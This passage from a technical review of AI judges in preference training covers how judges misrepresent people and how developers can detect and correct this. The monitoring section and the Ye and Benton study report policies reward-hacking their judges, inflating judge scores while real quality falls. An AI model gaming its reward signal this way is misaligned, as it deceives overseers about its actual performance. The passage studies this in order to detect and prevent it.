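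For the 14-billion-parameter policy, this raised the overall Arena-Hard score by 1.3 points, the same gain as in *Voting with the Graph*. For an 8-billion-parameter policy with a different training algorithm, the gain was 0.5 points. In a separate comparison, ordinary win rates scored 51.2, deleting arrows at random to break the cycles scored 51.6, and deleting the smallest set of arrows that breaks them scored 52.7. These gains are small, and GPT-4.1 judged the benchmark. Each figure is also the highest score at any training step in two runs, so the results are a poor guide to stability because a policy could collapse after its peak without changing the figure.

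Some of the deleted cycles are surely mistakes. The benchmark has one response per prompt that people preferred to the other three, so the judge must have made at least one error in any cycle that includes that response. But real populations can have cycles too, and the method removes those as well. In the earlier 20–40–40 example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Deleting any one arrow breaks the cycle, so the choice is arbitrary. If the program deletes the arrow from C to A, A gets the highest reward, although 80 per cent of people prefer C to A. If the choice varies randomly between groups, the rewards average out, and the method only adds noise. Self-play on the original preferences would instead settle on a lottery that gives B most of the probability.

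The developer can tell the two cases apart by having a sample of the target population vote on all three pairs. If the majorities also form a cycle, the judge's cycle reflects real preferences. Asking the judge again with the responses in the other order is cheaper and can expose cycles caused by position bias or chance, but a cycle that remains could still come from a consistent error by the judge.

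### When judges disagree with one another

Another way to look for errors without human labels is to compare two judges and see where they differ. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this in rubric-based training, where the judge scores each response against a written list of criteria for that prompt. They first trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately with each of five judges, keeping the criteria fixed. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Switching from the weakest judge to the best one therefore raised the score about as much as training with the weakest judge did. On science questions with known answers, the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

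The choice of judge also affected how long the policy's answers became. Before training, 4 per cent of its medical answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge raised this share to 16 per cent, and training with gpt-oss-120b raised it to 97 per cent.

Averaging two judges' scores worked less well than using the better judge alone. With Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.1 together, the policy scored 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 it reached with each judge alone. The researchers then ignored the roughly 5 per cent of responses on which the two judges' scores differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale. They gave each of these responses the average reward of its group, so that it had no effect on the update, and the policy's score rose to 0.347. A version with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, which also gave more weight to the more confident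 judge, reached 0.364.

The evidence for these gains has weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, although a grader from another model family gave a similar ranking. In one test, ignoring 5 per cent of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2 per cent lowered it to 0.273. It is hard to see why ignoring so few responses would do that much harm, so differences between training runs may explain part of both results. On the science questions, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five runs.

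Dropping the cases where two judges disagree can also discard ones worth keeping. Liu, Harrington and colleagues note that one judge may have correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed. If the judges differ because they reflect the tastes of two groups, dropping these cases is also a problem for a developer who wants to represent a population, because the policy can't learn from them what most people prefer. Dropping disagreements also leaves errors that both judges share in the training signal.

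### Monitoring a training run

None of these experiments measures whether a judge misrepresents people. Most use another model as the gold standard, and that model may misrepresent the same people in the same way. The others use answer keys, which don't exist for a population's preferences. The experiments do show that a developer has to keep checking the judge during training against a standard that doesn't supply the reward.

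*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checks the training judge every 25 steps against a panel of three stronger models. It reports the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the judge that the panel unanimously rejected. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's own scores did not reflect this decline, as they were highest at or near the end of every run.

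*Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a similar check every 20 steps and treats a widening gap between the training judge and a stronger one as a sign of exploitation. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect whether the gap widens. This helps in detecting exploitation, but the check would miss a judge that weighted two groups 40 to 60 instead of 55 to 45 throughout training. Detecting that error would require labels from the target population.

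A monitoring routine with people could work like this:

1. Before training, choose a set of prompts that includes many contested ones, and save the starting policy's responses to them.
2. At set intervals, sample new responses from the current policy, both to these prompts and to some new ones. Pair some of them with each other and some with responses from the starting policy and from the last version that passed.
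3. Collect fresh reference labels on these pairs from members of the target population, with enough people from each group to report its results separately.
4. Give the training judge the same pairs, with the same prompt and treatment of order as in training.
5. Compare the judge's choices with people's, and read a sample of the responses.

Periodic checks would cost little compared with labelling every training pair. The 1,200-step runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues took about 120 hours each, so checking every 200 steps would leave about 20 hours to collect each set of labels. At a dollar per label, six checks with 1,000 labels each would cost at least $6,000. With 1,000 independent votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about 3 percentage points.

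The clearest warning is a judge that increasingly prefers the current policy to an earlier version when people don't. Other signs are falling agreement on pairs that mix old and new responses, scores that bunch near the maximum, sudden changes in length or style, and groups whose votes move in opposite directions. In the 55–45 example, the misweighted judge moves the policy from answering A half the time to answering it 98 per cent of the time. The whole population would prefer the new policy's answers 49 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from a tie, but the larger group would prefer them only 40 per cent of the time and the smaller group 60 per cent. A split like this doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason to check the judge's group weights before continuing.

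Between rounds of human labels, signals that need no new labels can help decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without seeing them. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, and measuring it required no other judge. But it tracks how well the policy has absorbed the criteria, regardless of whom they represent. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when an automatic detector found signs of exploitation gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point.

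The developer should fix the stopping rule before training starts, because the judge's rising scores will always seem like a reason to train a little longer. A reasonable rule is to pause when the judge prefers the current policy to the last version that passed but people's votes don't show an improvement, or when any group's votes turn clearly against the current policy. The developer then collects a second batch of labels, since some pauses will happen by chance. With four groups and six checks, a test that gives a false alarm one time in forty would produce at least one false alarm in about 45 per cent of runs. If the second batch confirms that the policy has got worse for the population, the developer stops training and returns to the last version that passed. If it shows only that the policy is no better, the developer can keep the earlier version and correct the judge before going on.

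## Correcting a judge that misrepresents the population

When a check shows that a judge's picks differ from people's, the developer can add more judges, simulate the people, retrain the judge or correct its labels. These remedies need from zero to several thousand human labels per training run. Those that need the fewest labels mainly reduce noise, but the errors that distort a policy most are biases.

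### Adding more judges

A panel of several models needs no human labels. Each model compares the same two responses, and the majority's pick becomes the label. The case for panels rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters make mistakes independently, a majority vote gets more reliable as the number of voters grows.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent LLM judges are. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority's answer counted as correct. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the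 time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge.

The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With n = 9 and r = 0.391, this gives 9/4.128, or 2.2 votes. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 1/r, about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would be worth three independent ones.

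Judges' errors would be somewhat correlated even without a common bias, because all judges make more mistakes on hard items. But when Kohli accounted for this by grouping items according to how much people disagreed, difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap in accuracy with three groups and 13.5 per cent with ten. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69 per cent.

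The result was similar on RewardBench, a set of response pairs for which the correct choice is known. The panel was worth 2.0 votes and scored 92.7 per cent, while the best judge scored 95.5. However, a developer needs labels to find out which judge is best. The sentence panel beat the average judge, whose accuracy was about 67.5 per cent, so a panel is a reasonable choice for a developer without human labels.

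Voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose 52 per cent of people prefer B, and each judge picks A with probability 0.54. Even if the judges are independent, a majority of nine will pick A 60 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 will pick it 79 per cent of the time. By the jury theorem, when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Kohli's data showed signs of shared bias. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. About half of the mistakes on those items were false claims of a contradiction.

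### Simulating the people

Telling a judge to answer as a member of some group often moves its answers the wrong way. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) instead matches the population's combined answers, without requiring each simulated person to match a real one. A language model writes up to 300 profiles that combine traits such as ideology and values, then answers a survey's questions as each one. The system adds more profiles of the kinds that produce varied answers. A regression then chooses a small set of profiles and weights them so that their combined answers match the published results on 85 per cent of the questions. The other 15 per cent test whether the weights also work on questions the regression did not use.

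The method needs no labels from individuals and no demographic data, and it costs about $0.80 per survey. Across 14 surveys of US adults, its estimates of the share choosing an answer were typically off by about 12 percentage points. The same regression was typically off by 16 points with profiles written from the survey's topic alone and by 17 with profiles based on census data. Most of the benefit seems to come from the weights, since counting every profile equally on one survey doubled the typical error from 9 points to 18.

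Results for Hong Kong were worse, with a typical error of about 15 points. After the regression refitted their weights to Hong Kong's answers, profiles written for the United States did better overall than profiles written for Hong Kong. But the Hong Kong profiles more often did better on the questions where the two populations differed most, which is where misrepresentation matters.

To use this method on a judge, a developer would need population vote shares for several dozen response pairs in place of the published survey results. Wang, Khoo and Wang claim only that the weights carry over to new questions in the same survey, so weights fitted to answers about gun policy may not work for chatbot responses. An error of 12 points is also far too large to identify which response the population prefers when the vote splits 52 to 48 per cent.

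He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, simulate one real person at a time. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who compared responses from Anthropic's HH data and could choose either response or neither. Each annotator made 100 judgements per task and afterwards explained them aloud while watching a replay. To simulate a person's next choice, a language model first predicted whether the person would have a preference, and then which response they would prefer. For each prediction, they gave the model up to eight of that person's earlier judgements.

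The recommended version, which included the explanations, predicted 58.1 per cent of harmlessness choices and 55.8 per cent of helpfulness choices. With no information about the person, the same model scored 48 and 50 per cent, and random guessing would score 33. Examples from the right person worked better than examples from somebody else, so the method learns something about individuals. But across its settings, it was not significantly better than always guessing each person's most common answer.

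The simulation was least useful for people with unusual views. When an annotator disagreed with the consensus on a pair, it recovered their answer about 36 per cent of the time, little better than chance. A simulated panel would therefore probably make minorities look more like the majority than they are. It would also need a lot of human data. The researchers set aside 40 judgements from each person as examples, so a panel of 145 people would require 5,800 judgements with explanations, enough to consider training a judge on them directly.

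### Changing the judge's priorities

A judge can disagree with people because it assesses attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail differently, or because it gives them different weight. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by asking 21 judges to compare responses on 87 attributes as well as overall. The data covered 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 sources.

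The judges mostly agreed about the attributes. After the researchers excluded two judges with severe position bias, any two of the others gave the same attribute judgement 86 per cent of the time, even when they chose different winners. In one example about home workouts, 11 judges preferred one response and 8 the other. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found response A more insightful. They seem to disagree about how much insight and specificity matter.

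A simple formula describes these priorities:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight on that attribute, and b is a constant. To correct a judge, Cao and colleagues keep its attribute judgements and fit new weights to reference labels. If the judge overvalues length, for example, the fit can lower the weight on length without changing the model.

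This raised average agreement on new pairs from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. One source was unusually easy to predict from style, and without it the average gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5. The table compares reweighting with fine-tuning for four judges, by percentage agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Reweighted, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
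|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

With few labels, reweighting works better than fine-tuning for every judge. With roughly 37,500 labels, fine-tuning works better for three of the four, probably because it can also change how a judge assesses each response's attributes. Those assessments can be unreliable for important attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64 per cent of the time on which response was more factually accurate, and reweighting cannot correct a wrong assessment of accuracy.

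Some of the reference labels came from AI models or benchmark criteria, so not all of the gains show closer agreement with human preferences. The full method is also computationally heavy for a training loop, since comparing 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls per pair. A version with the six most influential attributes needs only 12.

Fitting separate weights to each group's labels may be more useful for representing a population. The developer could then combine the groups' predicted votes in proportion to their shares of the population, which an ordinary judge's single verdict doesn't allow. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to datasets, not groups of people, so this use would need to be tested separately.

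### Training a judge on people's choices

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small judge trained on human labels beat a panel of much larger ones at predicting where people prefer an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. People compared pairs of responses that had the same answer and advertisement but placed the advertisement differently (before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it). They answered six questions about each pair, including which response read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie. The study collected 18,576 judgements on 258 conversations, half of them with the advertisement marked as sponsored.

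Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly predicted 44 to 48 per cent of people's answers when the advertisement had a label, and 46 to 50 per cent when it didn't. Qwen3-8B initially predicted 40 per cent with a label and 37 per cent without. After DPO training on the human judgements, it reached 50.5 and 55.8 per cent respectively on conversations not used in training, and was significantly more accurate than a majority vote of the eight larger models.

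The vote failed partly because the models shared a bias. When the advertisement had no label, people most liked it late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges most liked it at the end. When it was labelled, people also preferred the end, but some judges greatly exaggerated this preference. On a scale where the four positions' scores add up to one, people gave the end 0.36 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.85.

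The data contain only one human judgement for each comparison and question, so where people disagree, even a perfect judge of majority opinion would often miss the answer of the one person asked. An accuracy of 56 per cent with three possible answers may therefore be better than it looks. The task is also very narrow. The responses differ only in where the advertisement appears, so the small judge may have learned little more than a few rules about position. Judging open-ended conversation would probably take more labels, and a general judge trained on them might not outperform the larger models.

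### Correcting the labels statistically

A developer can also leave the judge as it is, measure its bias on a small set of pairs that people have labelled too, and subtract that bias from the results on a large set. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs sets a cautious answer, A, against a direct one, B, and the judge prefers A in 54 per cent of them. For another 500 pairs drawn in the same way, the developer has both the judge's label and one from a randomly drawn member of the target population. On these, the judge prefers A 53 per cent of the time and people prefer it 47 per cent of the time. The corrected figure is

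54 − (53 − 47) = 48 per cent.

The correction reverses the judge's majority, but it is too uncertain to establish the winner. If the judge and the people disagree on 20 per cent of the 500 pairs, the standard error of the six-point gap is √((0.2 − 0.06²)/500), or 2.0 points. The judge's 54 per cent has a standard error of only 0.5 points. Together, these errors give a 95 per cent margin of about 4 points, so support for A could be from 44 to 52 per cent.

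The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 47 per cent with a margin of 4.4 points, so the 10,000 judge labels add very little. To show that a true share of 48 per cent is below half, the developer would need about 2,500 pairs labelled by both people and the judge, roughly as many as people would have to label without a judge. A million judge labels would reduce this to about 1,900. The judge helps much more when it rarely disagrees with people. If the judge and people disagreed on 8 per cent of the pairs instead of 20, the same 500 human labels and 10,000 judge labels would give a margin of 2.6 points.

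Kohli reports, from earlier work by Dorner and colleagues, that no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. Their debiased version of DPO reduces

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(judge's label) − (1/n) Σ w × [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(person's label)].

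Here ℓ is the DPO loss on one pair. The first sum covers the N pairs that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers the n pairs that both the judge and humans have labelled. The weight w corrects for the human-labelled responses coming from a different model than the one being trained. If the model being trained is twice as likely as the other model to write each response in a pair, that pair counts four times.

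When the judge and the person agree on a pair, it adds nothing to the second sum. When they disagree, the two losses differ by the gap between the responses' scores, so the correction pushes the scores towards the person's choice. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the corrected loss is lowest when the policy's scores imply 48 per cent support for A. With the settings of the 55–45 example, online DPO would then answer A 31 per cent of the time instead of 83. But given the interval for true support for A, the right figure could be anywhere from 8 to 69 per cent.

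The correction is also easy to overfit. For each pair on which the judge and people disagree, it adds a term to the loss that is proportional to the score gap and has no lower limit. A large policy could therefore keep reducing the loss by memorising those few pairs. The theory avoids this by assuming bounded rewards and a policy of limited complexity.

Xia and colleagues tested the method by reversing 40 per cent of preference labels at random and restoring the true label for a fifth of the pairs. The table shows the trained models' win rates, in per cent, against the starting model in the sentiment task and against reference responses in the other two.

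| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

These gains are large, but randomly reversed labels are noisy rather than biased. A more realistic test used a small Qwen3 model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed on 62 per cent of pairs. Debiased DPO won 79.1 per cent of comparisons, against 72.3 for ordinary DPO on mixed labels and 83.7 for training on the larger model's labels alone. This is evidence that the method works against a real model's errors, though no people took part.

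Xia and colleagues also propose a debiased version of IPO that corrects the judge as the policy changes, though the evidence for it is weaker. On summaries it won 71.7 per cent of comparisons, against 66.2 for the uncorrected online method, but a simpler offline version of IPO reached 73.1 without any correction. The debiased version also measures a policy by how often people prefer its responses to the frozen copy's. This is a Borda score, so even with perfectly corrected preferences the method could still choose red over blue for the five colour voters.

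### Updating the judge during training

A correction measured before training becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The weights in the debiased loss can adapt old human labels to new responses only if the labelled set contains similar responses. When the policy starts producing a kind of response that nobody has labelled, the developer has to collect new human labels.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study how many new labels this takes. The basic procedure is a cycle:

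1. Train the policy against a cheap judge.
2. Stop when an expert's scores for the policy's responses begin to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Collect the expert's written feedback and scores on fresh responses.
4. Update the judge with this feedback, then continue training.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Each judge started from the same model as its policy, and a stronger Claude model took the place of a human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 samples. The table gives each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from that training.

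| How the judge used the expert's feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 39 |
| As grading criteria in its prompt, revised during training | 35 | 35 |
| As fine-tuning data, in small batches | about 80 | 100 |
| As fine-tuning data, in large batches | 100 | 100 |

For both tasks, the small batches began with 3,000 expert samples and added 1,500 at each update. This matched direct training on research plans with a tenth of the expert's feedback, but full success on stories still took about a third. Revising the prompt took fewer resources but made little difference after the first round.

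The written feedback was important. When the judge learned only from the expert's scores, the policy exploited it within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the large batches. A judge given only the comments did as well as one given both comments and scores. He, Qi and colleagues likewise found that people's explanations improved their simulations. A developer who pays for human labels should therefore consider collecting reasons along with votes.

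For judges that used the expert's feedback in their prompts, having the expert review random responses worked as well as choosing those on which the judge was most inconsistent or disagreed most with the expert. Random samples are also better for measuring how well the judge represents people, because a sample chosen for disagreement makes the judge look worse than it is. The timing of the feedback mattered more than the choice of responses. Ye and Benton found that a policy's exploitation of its judge was difficult to undo once it had happened.

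Each method was run only once or twice, and a single expert is much easier to imitate than a population. Giving feedback on 3,000 stories means reading about three million words. If ten people had to read each story to show how opinions divide, the same amount of reading would cover only 300 stories. The experiments suggest that a few rounds of feedback can keep a judge close to one consistent standard, but keeping it close to a divided public would probably take many more labels.

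### Matching the remedy to the fault

The checks on a judge can narrow down what is wrong with it, and different faults call for different remedies.

| Fault | How it shows up | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent verdicts | Picks change when the developer repeats a question or swaps the responses | Average several calls in both orders, or use a panel |
| Wrong mix of groups | Simulated groups vote like the real ones, but the total is wrong | Reweight the simulated groups |
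| Wrong priorities | The judge sees the same differences as people but chooses differently | Reweight the attributes |
| Wrong perception | The judge also misjudges which response is clearer or more accurate | Fine-tune on human labels |
| A steady bias in the overall share | Judge and people differ by a similar amount in every sample | Correct the labels statistically |
| Errors that grow during training | The judge favours newer versions of the policy more than people do | Collect fresh feedback and update the judge |

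If a judge doesn't simulate groups separately, the developer may be unable to tell a wrong mix of groups from wrong priorities. Fitting new weights to a representative sample of labels can help with both, because it targets the population's choices directly. A steady bias can hide opposite errors in two groups, so the developer should measure the bias for each group before subtracting the average.

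Any remedy that uses human labels passes on any skew in the people who supplied them. If those people don't match the target population, the developer should first reweight their labels so that each group counts in proportion to its size, or use only labels from a panel randomly selected to match the population. The developer should also hold some labels out of the correction to test whether it worked.

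Sometimes the labels don't show which response the majority prefers, as in the example where support for A lies between 44 and 52 per cent. Only more human labels can resolve this, but a developer who can't afford them can choose a training method that depends less on which response has the majority. Robust training objectives limit the worst case but don't correct the judge. Under proportional alignment, the policy would answer A between 44 and 52 per cent of the time, a much narrower range than the 8 to 69 per cent under online DPO.
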